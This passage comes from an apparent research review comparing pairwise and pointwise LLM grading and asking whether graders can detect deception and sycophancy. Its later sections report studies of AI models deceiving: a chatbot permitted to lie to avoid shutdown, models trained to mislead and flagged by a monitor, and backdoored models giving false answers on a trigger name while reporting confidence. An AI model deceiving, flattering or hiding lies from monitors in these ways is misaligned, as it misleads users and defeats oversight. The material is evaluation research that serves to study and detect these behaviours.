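Excellent answers lost about 1.6 times as many points as intermediate ones but were about twice as long, so they lost fewer points per page. Removing the deductions and averaging the scores for each level raised the number of correctly ordered pairs of levels from 33 to 64 out of 90. GPT-5.4's pooled choices also ordered 64 pairs correctly. For this judge, changing the rubric therefore helped as much as switching to comparisons. The change may have worked only because longer answers also earn more points, and it made little difference to the lawyers' scores. Still, when an LLM judge's scores show no difference between answers, evaluators should check the rubric's arithmetic before running comparisons.

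Pooling helped GPT-5.4 less than it helped the lawyers. If a judge is right 59.9% of the time and makes independent mistakes, a majority of 17 judgments should be right about 80% of the time. GPT-5.4's pooled choices were right 71% of the time, whereas the lawyers' pooled choices came close to the accuracy predicted for them in the same way. With only 30 tasks, GPT-5.4's shortfall could be due to chance, but repeating the same mistakes across judgments would also produce a shortfall.

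GPT-5.4 also ordered the three levels more like the lawyers did when both compared answers. The average rank correlation between its order and theirs was 0.375 with choices and 0.200 with rubric scores. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlations were 0.611 and 0.242. The lawyers' pooled choices almost reproduced the planted order, so any judge that favours that order will agree with them, whatever its reason.

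In the original answers, all six planted qualities rose and fell together, as they rarely do in real work. The researchers therefore made new answers that mixed strengths and weaknesses, such as deep analysis with poor precision, and GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of them. It was right 58% of the time when it chose between the two answers and 45% when it scored them with a rubric, so the advantage of forced choice did not depend on the qualities moving together.

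### When an irrelevant feature differs

In the legal experiment, the most visible difference between two answers indicated the planted one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the most visible difference doesn't indicate the right choice. The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions, such as to answer in exactly three paragraphs. A program could check whether an answer followed the instructions, so the right verdict didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They then had GPT-4 rewrite correct answers to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering while still following all three instructions.

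An original answer and its rewrite form a null pair because they follow the instructions equally well. Four open-weight judges either scored single answers from 1 to 7 for following the instructions or chose which of two answers followed them better. The researchers allowed ties and told the judges to ignore length. Depending on the judge, the two answers got equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but only 2% to 7% of comparisons ended in a tie. In the other comparisons, the judges tended to pick the rewrite, though neither answer was better.

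A second test used different chatbots' answers to everyday questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge favoured, had another model rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles, and repeated the judgement. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when judges compared the answers and in about 9% when they scored them. The rates hardly varied between styles, and the 70-billion-parameter judges were no more resistant than the 3-billion ones.

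These flip rates measure how easily a verdict changes, not how often it is wrong. The rewriting model was told to keep the facts, but it may have improved some clumsy answers, and a flip would be reasonable in those cases. A neutral rewrite in the same style as the original would have shown how many verdicts change for no particular reason.

Part of the contrast also follows from the scale. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.1 points to a judge's impression of an answer, and the judge rounds to a whole number. The score will change for only about one answer in ten. But if the judge compares the two versions and its impressions have little noise, it will pick the assertive one nearly every time. The bias is the same size in both cases, but rounding usually hides it. Rounding would hide a real difference of 0.1 points just as often, so a judge's scores can resist irrelevant features simply because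 they are insensitive to small differences. The low noise also explains why comparison amplifies a bias more in models than in people. People's impressions fluctuate, so a small bias changes few of their choices, while a judge with stable impressions makes the biased choice nearly every time.

Rounding can't explain the results of the third test, in which one answer followed all the instructions and the other broke one, two or three. With the original answers, both methods usually identified the better one, especially when the other broke several instructions. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the faulty answer to sound more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores were therefore precise enough to register broken instructions. A judge reading one answer can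 check it against the instructions, whereas seeing two side by side draws its attention to whatever differs most between them.

One way to reconcile the two experiments is that comparing makes a judge more sensitive to every noticeable difference, including ones the question doesn't ask about. In the legal tasks, length favoured the answer that counted as correct, so the extra sensitivity looked like accuracy. In the formatting tasks, tone favoured the wrong answer, so the same sensitivity produced errors. The type of question also mattered, because a judge can check three formatting instructions one at a time but can't do this for overall legal quality. Tripathi and colleagues used judges from 2024, and newer models may be less affected by irrelevant differences.

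### Scores and choices on the same pairs

Alali and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They turned each model's scores into choices, counting equal scores as ties, and checked these against the order implied by the experts' scores. They also checked the verdicts the models gave when comparing replies against the same order. They tested 12 models with three styles of prompt on four qualities, giving 144 combinations. The methods did not differ significantly, with p = 0.073 for two replies to the same message and p = 0.188 for replies to different messages.

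This overall result combines large differences in opposite directions. Four of the models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations, so their converted scores were all ties and had a kappa of 0 with the experts. One of them, Command R 7B, reached a kappa of 0.218 when it compared replies for coherence. Like the radiologist who gave nearly every scan a 4, it detected differences that its scores didn't show. Qwen 2.5 72B used more of the scale, and its scores agreed with the experts more than its comparisons did. For coherence, its kappa was 0.353 with converted scores and 0.245 with direct comparisons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.053 to 0.163.

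The researchers' definition of the right answer favoured converted scores. The experts scored replies but never compared them, and their scores were equal in 224 of the 450 coherence pairs, so "tie" was correct about half the time. A judge that never called a tie but always picked the better reply when there was one would have had a kappa of only about 0.34. If Qwen 2.5 72B avoided ties as strongly as the judges in the formatting experiment did, that alone could explain why its comparisons did worse. Leaving out the tied pairs would show more clearly which method is better at identifying the stronger reply.

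Both methods did much worse on replies to different messages. Kappa for Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence fell from 0.245 to 0.059 with comparisons and from 0.353 to 0.076 with converted scores. The signal detection model predicts that both methods do worse when the replies don't share a prompt.

Alali and colleagues tried making the prompts more detailed, either by adding example replies with scores or by breaking each quality down into a list of questions to consider. Neither change significantly raised agreement with the experts (p = 0.231 across the three styles of prompt). With the list of questions, many models gave every reply the same score. An evaluator might do better by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, as Tripathi and colleagues did. Even a judge that always answers "1" may assign that score a much lower probability for some replies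 than for others.

### Agreement with people on creative writing

Comparing outputs doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge will agree with people. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) studied whether models write worse stories when the user reveals the requirements gradually. An LLM judge compared 30 pairs of stories, and one person also judged each pair, on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. Weighted kappa between the judge and the person was 0.544 for following the requirements and 0.078 for the quality of the writing. The two reached the same verdict on 19 pairs for requirements and 12 for writing quality, so a few different answers would narrow the gap considerably.

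The low figure may be partly due to unreliable human ratings. In a separate sample of 100 stories, three people scored each story on five qualities, and alpha between them ranged from 0.036 for originality to 0.232 for craft. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, even a judge that perfectly matched the average reader would have a correlation of only about √0.2, or 0.45, with that person. Averaging three readers' ratings gives a fairer test, and on this sample an LLM judge's scores had correlations of 0.437 to 0.633 with those averages. These results don't show that scores are better than comparisons, because the comparisons were tested against a single reader and on different stories.

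LLM scores can fail on creative writing too. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge scored human-written stories on 11 qualities, and its rank correlation with human scores exceeded 0.30 for only one of them. For surprise it was 0.01. People comparing outputs don't always agree with each other, and when they don't, a judge has no human consensus to match. When three annotators compared the outputs of two systems for *CreativeInstruct* (2026), kappa was 0.720 for creativity but −0.167 for quality, though both figures are imprecise because the annotators overlapped on only 14 prompts.

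### Order effects

An LLM judge reads both outputs in one prompt, usually labelled A and B, and may favour one position. Asking again in the same order won't reveal this bias, because the judge will probably repeat its answer. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and accept a verdict only if the judge picks the same output both times.

Suppose a judge's preference for output X over output Y is worth 0.5 in the units of the Bradley-Terry model, and its preference for whichever output comes first is worth 1. It will pick X with probability 82% when X comes first (0.5 + 1) and 38% when X comes second (0.5 − 1). If the judge always gives its most probable answer, it will pick the first output both times, and the evaluator will have to record a tie. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can convert them back to 1.5 and −0.5 and average these to recover the preference of 0.5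 for X, assuming the preference for the first output is equally strong in both orders.

Tripathi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and combined the probabilities. They left out OpenAI's GPT models as judges, partly because these had a strong position bias and the probabilities needed to correct it were not available. Singh and colleagues also swapped the order of their 30 pairs. The judge kept its verdict in 23 pairs when asked about following the requirements and in 25 when asked about the quality of the writing. It was therefore at least as consistent on writing quality, where it hardly agreed with people. Having the judge write down its evidence before deciding did not make it more consistent, as it then kept its verdict in 21 and 24 pairs respectively.

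If a grader gives the same verdict in both orders, position did not decide it, but a preference for long or assertive answers could still have. Swapping the order does not remove that preference, which is why verdicts still flipped so often in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues. Evaluators who discard inconsistent pairs should also report how many there were, because those pairs tend to be the hard ones and discarding them makes agreement look better than it is.

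Comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls to the model. Scoring 100 outputs takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. Comparing each output with one reference output in both orders takes 200. The verdicts from comparisons may also fail to fit any single ranking, which can't happen with scores. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B chose A over B and B over C but not A over C in 7.6% of the cases they checked, and the smaller Llama 3 8B did so in 10.8%. A judge that picked at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

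### Outputs with more than one reasonable label

Evaluators usually validate an LLM judge by counting how often it matches human labels, which assumes that each output has one correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues object to making raters pick just one label because several can be reasonable for the same output (rating indeterminacy).

Suppose raters label 100 answers as sycophantic or not. Thirty are clearly sycophantic and thirty clearly aren't. Either label is reasonable for the other forty, but the raters have to pick one and choose "sycophantic". Judge X labels all sixty clear answers correctly and calls the forty unclear ones "not sycophantic". Judge Y gets ten of the clear answers wrong and calls all forty unclear ones "sycophantic".

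| Judge | Matches the label that raters picked | Gives a label that raters find reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 100% |
| Y | 90% | 90% |

An evaluator who used the picked labels would choose judge Y over judge X, even though only Y makes real mistakes. Adding more raters wouldn't fix this, because they would all lean the same way on the unclear answers.

Comparisons that don't allow ties can mislead in the same way. If two answers are equally flattering, human raters may choose the warmer one and a model judge the longer one, and the evaluator will count the difference as the judge's error. If both choose the longer one, the evaluator will count it as a success. Letting the raters mark both answers as acceptable avoids this, even if the judge still has to choose one. But the judge then gets credit for every such pair automatically. If raters accept either answer in 40% of pairs, a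 judge that guesses will score about 70%, so the evaluator should report accuracy on the remaining pairs separately.

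## Whether graders can detect deception by comparing

A deceptive answer works only if the reader believes it is honest, so graders may find deception harder to see than clumsy writing or a broken formatting instruction. Psychologists have studied for decades how hard it is for people to detect deception, and their results on single statements allow a prediction for forced choice.

### Lies told by people

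*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths. The judges did not know the speakers, had no training or equipment, and had to decide immediately. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

The judges therefore called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive. The z-values are −0.075 and −0.279, so d′ is about 0.20. The forced-choice accuracy formula then predicts that judges who saw a lie and a truth together would pick out the lie about 56% of the time.

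Forced choice would remove the judges' tendency to trust people, but this would improve their accuracy by almost nothing. They called 57% of statements truthful, although half were lies in most such experiments. With a d′ of 0.20, even a judge with the best possible criterion would be right only 54% of the time.

The prediction of 56% could be too low for two other reasons. Differences between the judges' criteria could make d′ look smaller than it is, as may have happened with the speech deepfakes. The two statements could also come from the same speaker, which would help because some people seem shifty whether or not they are lying, and a judge comparing two statements by one person can ignore that. The table shows how much each would matter, and how many pairs an evaluator would need to show that judges can detect lies at all, with the same test as in earlier sections.

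| Assumption | Predicted accuracy of forced choice | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All judges use the same criterion, and the two impressions are independent | 56% | 600 |
| Judges' criteria vary with a standard deviation of 1 | 58% | 300 |
| Same speaker in both statements, correlation of 0.8 between the impressions | 63% | 120 |

Comparing two answers from the same AI model resembles the case in the last row. However, the correlation of 0.8 is only an assumption, and even with it, judges would be wrong in more than a third of pairs.

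Bond and DePaulo also give an average effect size, d, of about 0.40. Treating this as d′ would raise the prediction for forced choice to 61%, but the two numbers have different units. The effect size is the judges' advantage over guessing divided by the spread in accuracy between judges, so an advantage of 4 percentage points and a spread of 10 points give 0.40. Guessing alone would produce a spread of 10 points if each judge classified 25 statements. The effect size therefore depends partly on the length of the test, which makes the prediction based on the classification rates safer.

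The same difference in units helps explain an older disagreement. Reviews that counted correct answers had put accuracy at about 57%. Three other reviews, which included experiments where judges rated honesty on a scale, found effect sizes between 0.86 and 1.14, which Bond and DePaulo describe as large compared with most findings in social psychology. If those figures were values of d′, people would correctly classify 67% to 72% of statements.

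A weak ability can produce a large effect size when judges rate many statements. Suppose d′ is 0.2 and a judge rates 50 lies and 50 truths. The difference between the judge's two average ratings will be about 0.2, with a standard deviation of √(2/50) = 0.2. The effect size is then 1.0, but the judge would classify only 54% of single statements correctly. Similarly, graders may rate a model's deceptive answers as significantly less honest on average and still miss nearly half of them.

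Judges do not seem much better at detecting deception when measured by the ratings than by yes/no answers. Bond and DePaulo found that other measures of accuracy correlated highly with the percentage of correct answers. They also found that detection rates varied little from study to study, so better questions or scales would probably not have made these judges good at detecting lies.

### Agreement on who seems honest

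Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype that liars fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak, and they expect judges to disbelieve anyone who fits it. They also found that speakers seem more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. An innocent person with a lot to lose may therefore seem less honest than a relaxed liar, and judges who compare the two may all pick the wrong one.

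Judges who share a stereotype can agree often even when their accuracy is low. Suppose that d′ is 0.20 and that 80% of the noise in the judges' impressions comes from how honest the speaker seems to everyone. In forced choice, two judges would then agree on about 80% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.6, but each would be right only 56% of the time. Adding judges would hardly help, since even an unlimited panel's majority vote would be right about 56% of the time.

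Text hides fidgeting but leaves other cues, such as hedging and a confident tone. Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies they can hear more accurately than lies they can only see, which suggests that words and voice help more than appearance. Graders of AI outputs usually have only the words. Unlike a nervous speaker, a language model can also easily adopt any tone, so a cue that works for one model may mislead graders about another.

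### Questioning two chatbots when one may lie

Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, tested forced choice directly with a detective game. A player reads about an incident, such as an offensive message sent from a festival's email account, and questions two chatbots. Both run on GPT-4.1, but one is told always to tell the truth, while the other may lie when that helps it avoid suspicion. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions, and neither chatbot sees the other's conversation. The player knows that exactly one may lie and has to choose which one to shut off.

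The researchers ran the game in Italian for three days at a science festival. Players reached a verdict in 415 sessions and named the deceptive chatbot in 235 of them, or 56.6%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%. The 56.6% rate corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, and the interval to a d′ of 0.07 to 0.41.

The result is very close to the 56% predicted from human lies, but the interval is wide enough to be consistent with several of the assumptions in the table above. Players could also choose their own questions, unlike people in most lie-detection experiments. Nobody judged one chatbot at a time, so the experiment can't show whether having two helped. If the model is right, players judging single chatbots would have been correct about 55% of the time, and a test would need far more than 415 sessions to distinguish that from 56.6%.

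Some sessions probably came from the same people. Players shared one computer and could replay a scenario, and the game didn't record who was playing. If repeat players halved the effective number of sessions, the interval would widen to 50–63%. Replays could also have raised accuracy, since the game revealed which chatbot was deceptive after each verdict and a returning player could remember how it had talked.

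The evidence that at least some people detected something holds even if some players took part more than once. The game assigned the roles at random in every session, so a player who could not tell the chatbots apart had a 50% chance of being right in each one, however often they played. If nobody could tell them apart, 235 or more verdicts would be correct only about 0.4% of the time. But a few practised players could have supplied many of the roughly 27 correct verdicts beyond what guessing would give, so the 56.6% accuracy may not describe a typical visitor.

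### What the players compared

Players put many of the same questions to both chatbots in about 65% of sessions, but this made no clear difference to whether their verdicts were correct. The overlap between the questions averaged 0.56 in sessions with a correct verdict and 0.52 in the others (p = 0.23). Repeating questions should be the best way to use a pair, because a question that makes any suspect sound evasive then affects both answers. Asking more questions did not help either, and players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time.

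Players who asked about specific details of the case, such as times or access logs, were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for players who did not. Players who accused a chatbot of lying were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest. Both differences could be due to chance, and players chose their own strategies, so neither shows that a strategy lowers accuracy. Still, asking about details might fail because the players had no records to check the answers against.

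The scenario about stolen bank passwords shows the problem. The theft happened at 9:30 p.m. The honest chatbot had shut down at about 9:20 for roughly an hour, but it finds this embarrassing and mentions it only if the player asks about that time. The deceptive chatbot had been free to act since 9:00. A player who asks both chatbots where they were may hear an awkward story from the honest one and a smooth story from the deceptive one. The player can tell that the stories differ but has no log to show which is true.

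The answers did contain signs that players could have used. The deceptive chatbot hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the honest one, and asked the player a question in return about three times as often. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on answer length, hedging, questions and ellipses, and it identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of the sessions held out from training.

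They conclude that players ignored the most useful signal. That is a little unfair to the players, because the classifier had learned from hundreds of sessions with known answers and most players had probably seen none. Each sign is also weak by itself. A grader who called a single answer deceptive whenever it contained a hedge would be right about 57% of the time, no better than the players. An even simpler rule, picking the chatbot that used fewer words, was right 60.8% of the time. That is 17 more correct verdicts than the players gave, a difference small enough to be luck.

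The classifier may also have learned to recognise the effects of the chatbot's instructions rather than deception. The deceptive chatbot's prompts told it to "divert" when the player asked about the crime, and asking a question back is an easy way to do that. A model with different instructions might lie in long, detailed answers without hedging. A rule that treats hedging as a sign of lying would miss those lies, and it would also count against any honest model that admits uncertainty. Length posed the same problem in the legal experiment. An evaluator could train graders to look for hedging and see their accuracy rise on these chatbots without making them any better at spotting deception by other models.

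### Choosing between two deceptive answers

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used labels and pairs to answer different questions. They tested whether language models sound confident when they mislead people, and whether confidence makes the deception more effective. The models answered prompts that tempted or told them to mislead someone, and an LLM judge, called the monitor, flagged the deceptive responses.

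In the labelling task, 22 students marked single responses as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear. Both the students and the monitor saw the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, which ordinary users would not see. The monitor flagged 88.9% of the responses that the students had labelled deceptive, and 94.4% of its flags matched their labels. These figures and those for non-deceptive responses imply a kappa of about 0.75 between the monitor and the students, which is good agreement. But both could sometimes read a plan to mislead in the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well anyone detects deception from the answer alone.

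In the paired task, students saw two responses to the same prompt, both of which the monitor had flagged as deceptive. They chose which one was more likely to influence their own thinking or decision, or called it a tie. One response came from Qwen3-32B and the other from a version of that model that the researchers had trained on unethical choices.

The models had also reported how firmly they would defend each answer. Excluding ties and pairs with equal reports, students chose the response with the firmer report in 37 of 47 cases (79%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 89%). In one case, where the model defended misleading people because this would get a drug to patients faster, a student explained that the chosen response was more assertive and better justified.

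The 79% therefore measures persuasion, not whether students can tell which of two answers is deceptive. It can't measure agreement between students either, because the researchers collected only 64 judgments on 60 pairs. The two models' writing may also have differed in more than confidence, and Asad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of confidence.

Still, the result suggests that forced choice could go wrong when a deceptive answer is assertive and the honest answer to the same prompt is cautious. Graders may find the deceptive answer more convincing and call the honest one misleading, which would make d′ negative for such pairs. This may not happen often, however. In this sample, students rated deceptive responses as sounding slightly less confident on average than non-deceptive ones (7.44 versus 7.85 on a ten-point scale).

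### Graders who can see more than the answer

Several studies report good agreement among graders who labeled deception without comparing outputs. In most of these studies, the graders had evidence that a normal reader would lack.

For *DECOR* (2026), two experts in deception by language models labelled DeepSeek-R1's thoughts and responses in 600 scenarios. They looked for invented facts, concealed risks and vague framing that hides a problem. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was above 0.80 in most subject areas but only 0.554 for responses about education. Experts who use the same definitions can therefore disagree more in one subject than in another, and an overall agreement score would not show this.

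In *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators read the logs of a game in which some AI players were secretly imposters, and labelled the kinds of deception the imposters used. Kappa between the human annotators was 0.792. They were classifying an imposter's tactics, which is easier than working out who the imposter is, and one annotator labelled only 10 of the 48 matches.

*Four Bridges* (2026) also used a game. Three annotators applied a rubric to an AI player's behaviour in 24 runs, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71. The researchers call this tentative because it lies between the conventional thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800, and with so few runs the estimate is also imprecise. The annotators' kappas with the researchers' automatic classifier were 0.67, 0.78 and 0.95, so an evaluator with only one annotator could have judged the classifier nearly perfect or only fairly good, depending on the annotator.

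In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labelled answers to software engineering tasks. They checked 50 answers for whether the model recognised that the task was impossible or contradictory and gave a misleading answer anyway, and agreed on 92% of them. They checked another 50 for whether the answer helped the user deceive someone else, and agreed on 90%. These percentages include agreement by chance. If each researcher had labelled only a tenth of the first set deceptive, 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56.

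| Study | What graders labelled | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *DECOR* | Thoughts and responses in 600 scenarios | Kappa above 0.80 in most subjects, 0.554 for education responses |
| *Lies We Can See* | Imposters' tactics in game logs | Kappa 0.792 |
| *Four Bridges* | An AI player's behaviour in 24 game runs | Alpha 0.71 |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | 100 answers to software tasks | 92% and 90%, not corrected for chance |

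None of these scores measures accuracy. But these studies show that graders can agree well on labels for deception even when they label one output at a time.

### Missing facts or the answer format

The contrast between these studies and the detective game suggests that missing evidence limits detection more than the answer format does. The game's players had the supposed advantage of forced choice but were right only 56.6% of the time. Researchers who labelled one output at a time, often with access to the model's thoughts or a game log, mostly agreed with each other. This comparison is only tentative because the researchers were also better trained than the festival visitors who played the game, worked on different material, and were assessed on agreement rather than accuracy.

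The signal detection model gives a stronger reason to expect the same thing. Extra facts can raise d′, while changing the format mostly helps graders make better use of the d′ they already have. The table assumes that graders use the best criterion and that the two impressions in a pair are independent.

| d′ | Accuracy of a single judgment | Accuracy of forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as with human lies | 54% | 56% |
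| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

On these assumptions, forced choice adds at most about 8 percentage points. A document that let graders check the main claim might raise d′ from 0.2 to 2, which would add 30 points even if they judged one answer at a time. Comparison could help more than the table shows when the two answers have a lot in common, but it doesn't help a grader whose d′ is zero.

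Even when graders have the facts, the format may still affect how often they agree, because they can set different thresholds for deception. Asad and colleagues gave four LLM judges the same 600 responses, with the same instructions and evidence. Pairwise kappa ranged from 0.39 (the monitor and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 0.80 (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5).

Most of the disagreement in the worst pair came from a difference in how readily the two judges flagged responses. The researchers chose the responses so that the monitor had flagged about half. Judging by the published scores, Gemini flagged only about 150, and the monitor had also flagged about 135 of those. Even if the monitor had flagged all 150, kappa would have been only about 0.50. The two judges seem to have recognised many of the same responses as the most deceptive but to have disagreed about how much evidence a flag requires.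 Forced choice would remove that disagreement, as it did for the doctors who ranked eye images alike but labelled them differently. It would not show which judge had the better threshold, and nobody has established the right labels for these responses.

The benefit of comparing also depends on which of the three types of deception in *DECOR* an answer uses. If an answer invents a fact, a second answer that contradicts it shows the grader what to check, but the grader still has to check it. If an answer hides a problem by being vague, a direct answer beside it may make the vagueness easier to notice.

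Comparing could help most with concealment, since a grader who reads one answer may not think of what it leaves out. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. One answer warns about bleeding, and the other only lists benefits. A grader who sees both will probably notice the missing warning, while a grader who sees only the second might call it honest. But if the warning is false, the grader will wrongly penalize the honest answer for leaving it out. Comparison also favours long answers, because they leave out less. The detective game could not test this well, because its players heard two suspects describe separate actions, so neither suspect could supply the facts that the other was hiding.

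### False statements, misleading impressions and intent

People use "deceptive" to describe a false statement, an answer that leaves a false impression, or an attempt to mislead someone. Graders need different evidence for each, so two graders can disagree about whether an answer is deceptive even when they understand it the same way.

A grader needs a reliable source of facts as well as the answer to recognise a false statement, unless the answer contradicts itself or something the grader already knows. A false statement is not necessarily deceptive in the other senses, because the model may be mistaken.

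Deception can be defined as creating a misleading impression. True statements alone can do this, as in an advertisement that mentions only the favourable results of a trial. To apply the definition, a grader has to know which facts are missing and what a typical reader would conclude. Asad and colleagues gave their students this definition and told them not to guess at the model's intentions. It is the most practical definition for graders who see only the answer, provided they also have the facts.

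Intent is the hardest part of deception to see in an answer. In the detective game, the correct choice was the chatbot that had permission to lie. If it answered every question truthfully, players had no lie to find, so even perfect readers could not have been right in every session. In *Confidently Deceptive*, the monitor's instructions required evidence of deliberately misleading behaviour, but the students' instructions did not. The monitor and the students could agree so well partly because both read the model's reasoning, where a false impression and a plan to create one often appear together. They might agree less if they saw only the final answers.

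*SWE-DeceptionBench* also has a label for helping a user deceive someone else. This case is different because the user may know that the text is false and so not be misled by it. Graders can often recognize this kind of help from the prompt and the answer, without seeing the model's thoughts.

A model's own estimate of whether its answer is true can provide some evidence of intent. Asad and colleagues asked models for this estimate on two sets of prompts that did not request false answers. A low estimate from Qwen3-32B distinguished flagged responses from unflagged ones with an AUC of 0.88 on one set and 0.86 on the other. The festival players did far worse at choosing between two chatbots, although the target here was the monitor's flag, not a known lie.

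The method failed on models that other researchers had trained to give false answers whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a man's name. One Qwen model rated its false answers as 87% likely to be true on average, and its estimates distinguished them from correct answers no better than chance. The false answers would mislead a reader, but the model's reports gave no sign that it was knowingly lying.

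Comparing could still expose these models if the evaluator paired their answers to the same question with and without the trigger. The models answered correctly when the trigger was absent, so a grader would notice that the two answers contradict each other. The grader would need a source of facts to say which answer was false, and the contradiction would not prove intent to deceive. But noticing that a model changes its answer when an irrelevant name changes is much easier than judging from one answer whether the model is honest.

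## Whether graders can detect sycophancy by comparing

A sycophantic model may change its answer when the user states a view, much as the models with hidden triggers changed theirs when a name changed, so comparing two answers can expose sycophancy too. But a single answer is often enough to show flattery. If a chatbot calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece, a grader can recognize the flattery without checking a server log. Graders may therefore find sycophancy easier to detect than deception, even when they rate one response at a time.

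### Agreement on single responses

How well people agree about sycophancy depends on what they have to judge. For *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, three of the researchers labelled 200 cases. Their kappa was 0.87 on whether the answer was sycophantic, but pairwise kappa was only 0.35 to 0.46 on how the model's reasoning had drifted towards the user.

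Labels for agreeing with the user were less reliable in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Three people labelled each of 300 responses to check an LLM judge that decided whether a response suggested the user had done something wrong. On average, the people agreed with each other 75.2% of the time. The judge matched their majority label 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, which implies chance agreement of about 50%. If chance agreement between two people was the same, their kappa would have been about 0.50.

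*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited Google's Gemini models with 350 prompts written to invite sycophancy. Five people judged 73 of the responses. Their average kappa was 0.58 on a yes/no verdict and 0.21 on a sycophancy score from 1 to 5. The 0.58 leaves out one pair of raters whose kappa was undefined, and counting that pair as zero lowers it to 0.52.

The two kappas may not describe the same property. Keough derived the AI judge's verdict from a separate score for how far the model had refused the request. If he derived the human verdicts in the same way, the 0.58 measures agreement about refusing, and the 0.21 measures agreement about flattering. A model can refuse to help and still praise the user's idea. The human raters seem to have had trouble separating the two, because their sycophancy and refusal scores correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the AI judge on the same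 responses.

Keough does not say whether he weighted the kappa of 0.21, so it could also come from raters who ranked the responses similarly but used the scale differently. The responses were also harder to rate than usual, because he favoured ones on which the AI judge's repeated votes had differed.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) divides the judgment into three steps. A grader first decides whether the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description. The grader then decides whether the response moves towards the cue, and finally whether this makes the response less accurate, less critical or less balanced. A response is sycophantic only if all three answers are yes. Three annotators tried the rubric on 48 invented exchanges.

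| What the annotators judged | Agreement between pairs | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user give a cue? | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Did the response move towards it? | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Did this make the response worse? | 87.5% | 0.72 |
| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

Alpha was lowest for judging whether a cue was present, partly because most of the exchanges contained one, which raises chance agreement. But the annotators also agreed less often on this step than on any other, although it concerns only the user's message. Forced choice between two responses to the same message would remove this step, because any cue would be the same for both. The annotators would still have to judge whether each response had sacrificed accuracy or balance to please the user.

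An example from Li and colleagues shows what else a comparison might remove. A user says an advisor is overreacting and asks whether the introduction to a paper is clear enough for a top conference. One reply says the introduction has several strengths but suggests checking it for problems before submission. The other says the advisor is probably too cautious and the introduction sounds ready. Li and colleagues count only the second as sycophantic.

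However, the printed exchange does not include the introduction, so the first reply also praises writing that the model has apparently not seen. A strict grader could call both replies sycophantic, while a lenient one might accept the first. They would disagree about how to label the first reply, but both would presumably pick the second as more sycophantic. The example comes from the pilot material, but Li and colleagues report no separate result for it, and their annotators labelled exchanges instead of choosing between replies.

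In all four studies, some or all of the graders were the researchers. Keough was one of his five raters, and three of the others were family members. Two of Li and colleagues' three annotators were co-authors of the paper. People who have spent months discussing a definition probably agree about it more than outsiders would, so even these modest figures may overstate how much newly recruited graders would agree.

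### Ratings of planted differences

Planting a difference between outputs can show whether graders are right, which agreement scores can't do. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which researchers had instructed a chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. In each of two studies, nearly 300 people read one of 16 conversations and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery" and "Questioned A's assumptions", where A is the user. The researchers averaged eight of these ratings into a sycophancy score.

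The scores separated the two kinds of chatbot easily. The flattering chatbots averaged 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in the first of these studies, an effect size of 2.32. In the second, which used different conversations, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92, an effect size of 1.57. Each person rated only one conversation, so these effect sizes are close to d′ for a single set of ratings. (The effect sizes for lie detection were not, because they described averages over many statements.)

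A person's average rating would correctly classify about 88% of conversations with a d′ of 2.32, and about 78% with a d′ of 1.57. Fewer than ten people per chatbot would be enough to show a difference, so forced choice was not necessary to detect it, even though the ratings included all the variation in strictness between people.

The test was easy, however. A chatbot that challenges the user differs from one that flatters them in more than sycophancy, and readers could have relied mainly on whether the chatbot disagreed. Two of the eight statements are directly about this. A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right would score high on them, because the scale doesn't depend on the facts. Rehani and colleagues designed it for personal and moral questions without a known right answer.

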